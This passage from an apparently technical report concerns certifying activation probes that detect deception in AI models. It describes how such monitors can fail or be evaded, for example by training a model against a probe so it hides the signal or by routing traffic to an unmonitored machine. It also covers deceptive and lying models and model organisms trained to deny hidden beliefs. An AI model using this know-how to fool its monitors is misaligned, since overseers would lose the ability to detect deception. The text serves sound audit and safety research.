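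A developer that fits the detector also has a lot of influence over how well it works. In the long-prompt tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of attacks, while the selected probe, trained on the same short examples, missed 3%. A developer could use an auditor's corpus exactly as specified and still produce a useless detector by choosing the wrong kind of probe. The auditor therefore also has to specify how the detector is trained, including which layers it uses and how it combines token scores.

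A developer that receives the finished weights could also use the certified detector to penalise its model during training. The model might then learn to keep the pattern that the detector picks up out of its activations while behaving as before. Booth describes a new Goodfire technique that uses a probe in this way to penalise cheating. Goodfire wants the technique to make models better behaved, and has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

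#### Training on the developer's premises

The third possibility is for the auditor to train the detector inside the developer's offices, so neither the model nor its activations have to leave. OpenAI has begun to give outsiders roughly this kind of access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved copies of a model), depending on the job. A checkpoint and the software to run it are enough to produce activations.

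Goodfire's researchers will use the access to study models during training. They may well train probes as part of this, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for their work is OpenAI's own staff. That makes Goodfire more like a contractor than an independent supplier of detectors that OpenAI could not switch off.

Critics think the access is too narrow. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves team members and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this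 kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential details, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Some of these restrictions matter more than others for training a detector. An auditor can fit a probe without reading anyone's messages, but it needs to choose which layers to read and confirm that the checkpoint is the model customers will use. It also needs to record a hash of the finished weights before it leaves, or the developer could change them afterwards.

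The bigger obstacle may be the auditors' time. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and a detector needs retraining whenever the model changes enough. A developer that releases several models a year would need auditors on site almost permanently. Supplying a corpus would be far less work for them, so a way to check that the developer fitted the weights honestly would be useful.

### The retraining check

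For a simple linear probe, such a check exists. A standard way to train one is regularised logistic regression, which looks for the weights w and offset b that make this quantity as small as possible:

J(w, b) = average loss + λ(‖w‖² + b²)

The loss for a deceptive example is −log(score), and for an honest one it is −log(1 − score), so confident mistakes are penalised most. The second part, the regularisation, adds up the squares of all the weights and the offset and multiplies the total by λ, a positive number that the trainer fixes in advance. This discourages very large weights. The resulting function is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so two people who start from different weights but use the same corpus, activations and λ should end up with nearly the same probe. If an auditor refits the probe and the result clearly differs from what the developer submitted, the developer did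 not follow the recipe.

Take a model with a single activation, and a corpus with one deceptive text, where the activation is 1, and one honest text, where it is −1. The best offset is 0 by symmetry, which leaves

J(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)) + λw²

With λ = 0.1, the minimum is at w ≈ 1.18, whether the search begins at 0 or at 5. Without regularisation, there is no minimum. The loss is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows, so the final weight depends on when the trainer stopped. Real probes often have this problem, because thousands of activations per token usually make it possible to separate a few hundred examples perfectly.

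The auditor may be able to check the submitted weights without refitting the probe, by calculating the slope of J at those weights. This takes one pass through the recorded activations. The slope is zero at the correct weights, and because of the regularisation, the submitted weights can't be further from the correct ones than the size of the slope divided by 2λ. In the example, a submitted weight of 1.17 has a slope of about −0.003, so it must be within 0.015 of the correct value. A weight of 0.1 has a slope of about −0.46, which is far from zero. In practice the auditor would allow a small tolerance, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

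All this assumes that the activations are genuine. If only the developer records them, it could run the corpus through another model or alter the numbers before handing them over. The auditor needs to produce the activations itself on the developer's premises, or have attested hardware produce them. Refitting also doesn't help if the corpus is bad, which is why the plan for Geometry of Trust called for an independent body to be in charge of the examples.

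A more serious limitation is that the best production probes are not plain logistic regressions. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's output over 16 tokens during training, which on its own would keep a single lowest point in the training loss. But they also give more weight to the tokens the probe scores as most suspicious, which removes the guarantee of a single lowest point. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

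Many of the probes Kramár and colleagues used were small neural networks, which can turn out differently depending on the random seed that sets their starting values. The team trained each kind of probe with 100 different seeds and kept the one that did best on a separate set of examples. Performance varied noticeably between seeds. An auditor given the seed could try to repeat a training run exactly, but a dishonest developer could train 100 probes correctly and submit the one whose blind spot suited it best. To prevent this, the auditor would have to pick the seeds, or fix the rule for choosing among them before training starts.

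A regulator could require plain linear probes, but they would be less accurate. Kramár and colleagues tried to improve theirs by keeping its weights and changing how it combined token scores, using the peak of a running average. It then missed fewer than 2% of the attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Alternatively, a reproducible linear probe could run alongside a stronger detector that nobody can check by reproducing it, and the auditor could investigate cases where they disagree.

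## How an outsider can tell a working detector from a placeholder

Refitting a probe can confirm that the developer followed the agreed recipe, but that recipe can still produce a detector that doesn't work. To find out whether the detector works, an outsider has to run it on texts with known answers. This exposes the crudest placeholders within minutes. A detector that only reacts to suspicious words is much harder to catch, because it does well on most ordinary tests.

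| Cause | Cheapest test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output, for example from weights of zero | Score a few very different texts and see whether the scores differ | Scores that vary but mean nothing |
| A threshold that no score reaches | Compare the threshold with the scores of known positive cases | A threshold that easy test cases reach and real ones don't |
| A random direction in place of trained weights | See whether positive cases tend to score higher than harmless ones | A lucky direction that somebody picked out of many |
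| Weights made for another model or layer | Score some fixed texts and compare the results with scores recorded at training | Weights that were already useless at training |
| Reliance on topic words | Score harmless texts full of alarming words | Other cues that the tester didn't think of |
| Fitting to a known test | Score new cases that the trainer has never seen | New cases in the same style as the old ones |
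| An alarm that nobody receives | Trigger an alarm and ask the person who should have received it | A recipient who ignores the genuine ones |

Most of these can happen by accident. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a family of models whose software rescales the last layer's activations before returning them, but not those of the other layers. A probe trained on the raw activations and run on the rescaled ones would load normally and produce scores, with no error message. Comparing a few of those scores with the recorded ones would reveal the mistake.

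### Recall, false positives and AUROC

A test on labelled texts produces four counts. For a deception detector, these are the deceptive texts that it flags (true positives, TP) and misses (false negatives, FN), and the honest texts that it flags (false positives, FP) and passes (true negatives, TN). Two rates summarise them:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, and one that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero, so neither rate alone shows that a detector works. A detector that ignores its input flags deceptive and honest texts at the same rate, such as 30% of each, so its alarms give no information about whether a text is deceptive.

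Aerospace engineers face the same problem when they test whether inspectors can find cracks in spacecraft parts. NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) requires flaw-free specimens as well as flawed ones, because an inspector who calls every spot a flaw will find 100% of the flaws. According to Prosser (2023), a NASA study from the 1970s had no flaw-free specimens, so nobody could calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

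Researchers often report a third number, AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the positive case and S⁻ is the score of the harmless one. If two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, while one with constant output ties in every pairing and gets 0.5. A random direction usually gets close to 0.5 too.

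AUROC is a good test of whether a detector's scores contain information, but it doesn't depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 1 turns a detector into a placeholder without changing its AUROC. One real monitor came close to this by accident. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested activation monitors on an AI agent that had just read text planted by an attacker. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would do what the attacker wanted. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved.

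A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful case at the threshold the operator has to use. Suppose every harmful case scores 0.6, while of 100 harmless cases, 92 score 0.1 and eight score 0.95. A harmful case scores higher than a harmless one in 92% of pairings, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful cases also flags the eight harmless ones, which exceeds the 5% limit on false positives. To stay within the limit, the operator has to set the threshold at 0.95 or higher, where the detector misses all the harmful cases. A certifier therefore needs the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold set in the detector package, whatever the AUROC.

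### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of deceptive texts. The chance that it catches all of n test cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the number of cases at which a perfect result would be surprising, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A detector that misses at least 10% of positive cases has less than a 5% chance of catching 29 out of 29. A perfect result on 29 positive cases therefore supports a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence. The calculation gives a minimum of 28.4 cases, which rounds up to 29.

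The same formula works for false positives, with p as the share of harmless texts that the detector flags. For p = 0.01, n is 298.1, so 299 harmless cases without a false alarm support a false-positive rate below 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same figure for AI models that must produce harmful output less than 1% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that 2,995 such cases are needed to support a rate below 0.1% for tools that detect AI-written text. Dividing 3 by the target rate approximates the number of cases needed.

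NASA already uses 29 flaws to test inspectors of critical metal parts. *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, explains that an inspector who misses one of the 29 may get 17 more. Finding all of those makes 45 out of 46, which would also support 90% detection if it were a single test. But the second chance makes the exam slightly easier than it looks. An inspector who misses exactly 10% of flaws passes the first round 4.7% of the time and passes on the second chance another 2.5% of the time, or about 7% in total. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that a tester who decides when to stop based on the results needs a different calculation. A certifier should fix the number of cases in advance, especially if the developer can keep resubmitting.

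Good detectors also often fail tests that allow no errors. Google's selected probe for cyberattacks missed 8.6% of short ones, which is within the 10% limit, but a probe with that miss rate would catch all the cases in a 29-case test only about 7% of the time. A larger test that allows some errors is fairer. For example, no more than 12 misses in 200 cases supports the same claim of a miss rate below 10%. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass this test about 80% of the time, compared with 23% for the 29-case test.

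Showing that a detector isn't flagging texts at random takes far less evidence. A detector that flagged 1% of all texts by chance would flag three or more of 29 deceptive ones only about 0.3% of the time. Three catches would be poor performance, but they would rule out a placeholder that flags texts at random.

#### Independent and representative cases

All these numbers assume that each case is drawn independently from the kind of text the detector will be used on. Twenty-nine rewordings of one lie aren't independent, so they are closer to one case than to 29. *Two Conformal Constructions* adds that texts by the same author, or from related prompts, can break the assumption.

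Real examples of an AI model misbehaving are scarce, and the obvious remedy is to have a language model write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried this for training a spam detector, starting from one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of examples with machine-written spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but using machine-written spam to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the detector worse. Some of the generated messages were nearly identical. A tester who turned 29 real cases into 290 this way would have far fewer than 290 independent cases.

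A representative sample is harder to get. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on a 70-billion-parameter model. In most of the 2,928 deceptive responses, the model was following an instruction to deceive. Only 122 were spontaneous, and the detector could barely tell those from truthful ones. A random sample of 29 deceptive responses would contain about one spontaneous case, so the detector could look excellent while missing the behaviour that worries people most. A certificate that covers both kinds needs at least 29 cases of each, and someone must be able to label spontaneous deception correctly, which is itself difficult.

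### One million requests a day

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles one million daily requests. If each took five minutes to review, the work would keep more than 100 people busy full-time.

The number of real cases those reviewers would find depends on the base rate, the share of requests that have the property. The table is based on an assumed recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

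| Real cases per million requests | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Lowering its false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision in the second row from 8% to 47%. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) also gives 47% for a watermark detector with the same rates. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a real activation detector that predicts when AI agents will fail at a task. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a quarter of its alerts are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail.

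Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where the rate of deception should be higher. For a sealed monitor, that might mean running the detector only when an agent is about to move money or change its own permissions.

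A stated false-positive rate also needs a unit. Gao calculates that if a monitor checks a conversation ten times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, 40% of harmless conversations will trigger at least one, assuming the checks are independent. At 1% per check, the figure is just under 10%. A developer who measured 1% per message could truthfully report "1%" to a regulator who thinks it means 1% of conversations.

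Frequent false alarms help an outsider spot a detector that isn't working. A working detector with a false-positive rate near 1% would raise alarms over a million requests, so an empty log would show that something had gone wrong. An operator could get around this check with a placeholder that flags 1% of requests at random, so the outsider also needs to test the detector on cases with known answers.

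### Unannounced challenges to the running monitor

A detector can pass every test before deployment and still be missing from part of the live service, because the operator can send some requests to a second, unmonitored machine. An auditor can look for this by posing as a customer:

1. Before deployment, the auditor runs a stock of challenge texts through the certified detector on the certified model and records the scores.
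2. At unpredictable times, it sends some of these texts through ordinary customer accounts, mixed in with harmless requests.
3. It then asks for the monitor's signed records of those requests and compares the scores with its own.
4. For texts that should have triggered an alarm, it checks whether the alarm reached the person or system named in the detector's rule.

If the detector is inactive on a random tenth of traffic, there is a 90% chance that it is active for any given challenge. The chance that it is active for all 29 is 0.9^29, or about 5%. This is the same formula as before, with the same limits. If the detector is inactive on only 1% of traffic, it takes 299 challenges to have the same 95% chance that at least one finds it inactive.

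Comparing scores makes this work even for a mediocre detector. If it catches only 60% of deceptive texts, the auditor can reuse the ones it caught in the earlier run, and any miss then means that something has changed. Scores on the text that the auditor sent should match closely as long as the service adds the same hidden instructions to each request. Scores on the model's replies vary because the replies themselves differ from one run to the next. That is a minor problem for a detector of dangerous requests, since the auditor can write the requests, but testing a deception detector this way requires the auditor to get the model to deceive on cue.

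The assumption of randomness fails if an operator wants to leave one large customer unmonitored, because it will send that customer's traffic to the other machine and everyone else's to the monitor. The auditor would never detect the gap from its own accounts, however many challenges it sent. To find it, the auditor would need to send challenges through that customer's connection or count all the operator's computing power.

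The auditor also uses up its challenges, because the operator's staff may read any text that triggers an alarm and could then recognise it and treat it specially if it is sent again. Staff could also identify the auditor's accounts, for instance if they were all opened in the same week and send only strange requests.

### Control tasks with random labels

Counting a detector's errors cannot show what it responds to. Researchers have three other checks for that, but each tests something narrower than people sometimes assume.

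Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether a probe's accuracy came from the model's activations or from the probe's own ability to memorise. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising words. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

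| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes appear to perform equally well on the real task. The control task shows that the neural network could have got its score almost entirely by memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

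A certifier could adapt this test to deception probes by giving each scenario in the corpus a random label, shared by all its texts. If the developer's type of probe learns these labels and then applies them correctly to unseen texts from the same scenarios, its original score may show only that it recognises scenarios. Giving each text its own random label would not work, because no probe could predict the labels of unseen texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar approach, shuffling labels among cases at the same position, to test whether its probes simply read how far along the model was in its reasoning. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

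Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that selectivity penalises memorisation for no good reason, since knowing a language partly depends on memory. They would use the most accurate probe. The objection has some force for detectors, because memorising well-known scam phrases is part of a detector's job. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a language model with random weights replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations too, and doesn't isolate the probe as Hewitt and Liang intended.

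For detectors, a control for luck may be more useful. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, re-examined published probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The original researchers had averaged the difference in activations between paired prompts to get a direction, then reported the layer that separated the test cases best. Noël repeated the procedure after flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random, which removes the meaning. The meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, measured as distance from an AUROC of 0.5. With dozens of layers to choose from, one will usually look good by chance. A developer can avoid this by choosing the layer on training data alone, as *Why2Speak* (2026) does.

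A good result on a control task makes memorisation and luck less likely explanations, but it doesn't rule out that the detector is responding to topic words. In a badly made corpus, those words predict the labels, so the probe can learn them as a general rule and still do badly on random labels.

### Text-only baselines

The easiest way to check whether a probe relies on topic words is to train a simple classifier on word counts from the same corpus, without using activations. An auditor can do this on a laptop without access to the model. If the classifier does about as well as the probe, the test was too easy to show that the probe had learned anything beyond topic words.

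In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set, but a classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The probes did far worse on new data. One that had scored 99.4% after training on a set of forbidden questions caught 0.0% of the harmful requests in a different collection.

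They also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these, depending on the model and data. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes work in the sense that their scores are far from random, but they detect phrasing rather than the harmful requests a regulator would want them to detect.

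Other probes have beaten text-based classifiers. The attention probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) clearly beat a word-statistics classifier at recognising high-stakes conversations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and text-based classifiers about 62%. In *Why2Speak*, probes were only slightly better than a text baseline before the model began to reason, but much better afterwards.

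A high baseline score is a reason to replace the challenge set. Kaur shows that the evidence a test provides depends on how much more often good systems pass it than bad ones. If word counting gets 95% of the cases right and a true deception detector would get 97%, each additional case of the same kind adds very little evidence. The test set for Noël's probes had this problem. Most of the positive cases were multiple-choice questions and the negative ones were ordinary user requests, so words like "choice" and "write" were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.993.

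Better test cases come in matched pairs. *Evaluating Deception* recommends giving every attack a harmless counterpart with the same urgency, tone of authority or request for money. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) built honest texts that look deceptive, including sarcasm, recitals and translations. Two published deception probes often flagged them.

A probe that beats a word counter has only beaten the baseline somebody chose, which doesn't prove that it has found a hidden intention. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. Gao makes the same argument about monitors. A sufficiently powerful text classifier could therefore, in theory, match any probe that reads the same input. That is no reason to reject the probe, which may still take much less compute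 to run.

### Changing the activations

The most ambitious check alters the activations along the probe's direction and observes whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers can add a multiple of w to push the model towards the property, which they call steering, or remove the part of the activations that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

In the three-number example, w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and h = (2, −1, 0.5), so w·h is 2 and ‖w‖² is 3.5. Removing the component of h along w gives h′ ≈ (1.14, −1.29, 1.07), so w·h′ is zero. The probe's score falls from 0.73 to 0.27, the score from the offset alone. If the model also stops deceiving, the direction is probably related to deception.

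Accurate probes often fail this check. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction linked to models flipping their answers. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632 changed nothing, even though the score was statistically significant. Removing one at 0.710 also changed nothing, while removing one at 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect when a model was making things up, but steering along their directions corrected it 0% of the time.

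The best direction for detecting deception can differ from the best direction for steering it, partly for mathematical reasons. Suppose one activation carries a deception signal plus background noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), because this cancels the noise. But deception changes only the first activation, so steering along (1, −1) also disturbs the second, which is unrelated to deception. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. Developers can reduce the mismatch with a small loss of accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a strong effect on later layers, which improved steering substantially but lowered median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%.

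Removing a single direction is also a weak test of whether a model uses the information in it. Jiang removed probe directions from small models and trained new probes on what remained. In every case checked, a new probe recovered essentially all the original accuracy, because the model stored the same information in other directions. If behaviour doesn't change after a removal, the model may be using another copy. Jiang's alternative removes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The random comparison is needed because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour.

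A detector that fails an intervention test may still be a working detector, because it can rely on a signal that accompanies the behavior without causing it, as a smoke alarm detects fires by their smoke. The test matters more if the developer claims that its detector reads the model's intention to deceive, since Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about causes need evidence about causes. The test also requires changing activations inside the model. A monitor that only reads activations doesn't allow this, so an auditor would normally have to run the test on the developer's premises.

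### The minimum evidence

A third party shouldn't accept a detector as working without seeing at least the following:

- Error counts for the exact detector package, at its final threshold, on cases that the trainer did not choose and has not seen. There should be at least 29 positive cases for each kind of behaviour that the certificate names, and at least 299 harmless ones. A busy service needs thousands of harmless cases. Supporting a false-positive rate below 0.05%, roughly the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags, takes 5,990 without an error.
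- The score for every case, so that the third party can calculate AUROC and see how close the threshold is to the scores.
- The results of a text-only baseline on the same cases, which should include harmless texts matched to the positive ones.
- The expected number of alarms per day, and the share likely to be real, at several base rates.
- Signed records from unannounced challenges, showing that the live monitor gives the expected scores and that the alarms reach someone who can act on them.

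The list should include control tasks when the detector is a neural network or when the developer picked the best of many layers. Interventions can stay optional unless the developer makes a causal claim.

Few existing detectors would pass. Gao applied similarly strict conditions to activation monitors on four test datasets, and none qualified as a valid alarm. Two of the datasets had too few independent cases to tell either way, so collecting enough cases may be a certifier's first large expense.

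## How far tests can validate detectors of deception and other hidden states

To count a detector's misses, a certifier needs known positives, cases that definitely have the property being detected. These are easy to collect for spam, because a person can read a message and label it. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model was trying to do. A model that makes a false statement could be lying, mistaken or playing a character. Sabotage and departures from an assigned role raise the same problem. An AI agent that deletes a company's backups may have misread its instructions, and a bank's chatbot that recommends a rival's account may just be giving good advice.

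Researchers have found partial ways around this, and the best deception probes of late 2026 do well on tests that earlier ones failed. These results support narrow claims about specific kinds of test cases, but they don't justify certifying that a probe detects deception in general.

### A property with observable labels

Some properties leave a record that anyone can check. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on AI agents, which complete tasks by calling outside tools such as a calculator or a stock-price service. One probe reads the agent's activations just before each step and predicts whether the step needs a tool. A dataset of recorded tasks provides the correct next action for every step. In a replay of 760 tasks on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, the agent failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of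 these.

Tatsat and Shater then ran their probes on a second benchmark without retraining them. The tool-need probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 88% on GPT-OSS and from 71% to 78% on Google's Gemma 3. The accuracy of a second probe, which rates the next action as low, medium or high risk, fell from 90% to 47% on GPT-OSS and from 89% to 44% on Gemma. In one stock-trading task, it rated every step as high risk, including a simple account lookup. The risk labels came from lists of keywords, and Tatsat and Shater expected problems when they applied the same scheme to unfamiliar tools.

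The published counts also show that a placeholder that always answered "low" would have scored 89%, close to the original 90%, because 876 of the 987 test steps were low risk. Anyone with the data can check this, because the right answers don't depend on what the model believed.

### Why lies are hard to label

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), argues that the shortage of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. It focuses mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Many apparent examples of strategic deception have simpler explanations.

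A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something similar. To tell such a reflex from planned deception, a tester has to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one scenario from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. That looks more like fiction than an attempt to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether MASK's prompts resembled real use, most rated them far less plausible than prompts from actual customers.

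A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, it was being honest when it falsely said "I am Qwen".

Observers usually infer what a person or animal believes from its actions by assuming it has a particular goal. A dog that keeps returning to an empty bowl probably wants food and believes some may appear. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the words it produces.

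#### Lying as a narrower target

Many researchers have switched from deception to lying, which they define as stating something the model believes to be false, so that they don't have to establish what the model intends. They still have to establish what it believes. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, uses this definition and covers both lies that models tell on instruction and lies that researchers trained into them. Existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings.

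But some of its labels are doubtful. One part uses questions about dangerous biology, and it counts a wrong answer under a harmful framing as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless framings. Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3, which often gave a wrong letter followed by a statement that the error was deliberate and meant to disrupt the user's plan. This open admission makes it unlikely that the model was trying to deceive the user.

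*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used another model to check the benchmark's answers for Llama 3.3, a widely studied open model from Meta. The checking model's verdicts contradicted 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones, largely because the quiz behind the benchmark seems to contain many wrong answers. If those verdicts are right, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the answers labelled as lies in this part of the benchmark.

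Researchers also disagree about whose beliefs determine whether a model is lying. Suppose a user tells a model to play a flat-earther, and it says the Earth is flat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie because the model's default assistant would say otherwise and because the false statement could mislead a user whatever the reason for it. Someone who judges the statement by the character's beliefs would label it honest. A detector could score 100% under one definition and 0% under the other on the same texts, so a certificate has to state which definition the tester used.

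### What early deception probes responded to

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They gave Llama 3.3 statements of fact, paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers in role-play scenarios at a false-positive rate of 1%.

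Two later teams rebuilt the probe and got lower figures. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a recall of 87%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless texts, when it should have averaged the scores within each text first. With that corrected, recall fell to 73%, a drop unrelated to the probe's weights.

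A bigger worry is that such probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained similar probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, and all scored an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction and given the correct answer. The probes gave these correct answers the same high scores as the actual lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive that the model did not carry out, but a probe that only recognised the prompt would produce the same result.

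The probes also did badly on other kinds of deception. On the largest Gemma model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.15 on examples from MASK, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Changes of style, such as answering like a pirate or in verse, reduced the same model's probe to chance. But after Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probes averaged about 0.98 on four styles left out of training.

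Von Klinski and colleagues looked for the shortcuts directly. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half as the ordinary assistant and half as characters such as a medieval physician or a moon-landing denier. In the first test, every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. When the team put both true and false answers under the character prompt, the main Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

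One follow-up test uses an instruction to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. It compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. Seven of the eight earlier probes ranked the true answers as less truthful than the false ones. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually goes together with dishonesty in a well-behaved model. The eighth probe did not make this mistake, but its scores were reversed on several of the other tests.

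The team then trained a probe on examples where telling the truth meant disobeying an instruction. It scored 1.000 on this test and 0.976 on the character test. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the team designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The character result is more encouraging. Other shortcuts probably remain. On a newer Gemma model, one earlier probe passed all three of the team's shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the character test.

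### Models trained to misbehave

Testers who need more realistic positive examples can train a model to misbehave in a chosen way. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The tester knows what training the model received but not necessarily what it learned. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

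So they built 13 of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours on two versions of Qwen. The procedure was:

1. Write instructions describing a behaviour, such as treating every user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.
2. Have the model answer about 2,000 questions under those instructions, writing out its reasoning.
3. Remove the instructions and train the model on the answers, after another model has lightly edited them.
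4. Check for the belief on tasks outside the training data. When translating "I was very pleased" into French, for example, the model should use the feminine form.

On tasks of this last kind, the gender organisms behaved as intended in 60% of cases on the older Qwen and 78% on the newer one. The team then compared detectors on the organisms' lies and on lies that models were instructed to tell.

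| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, organisms |
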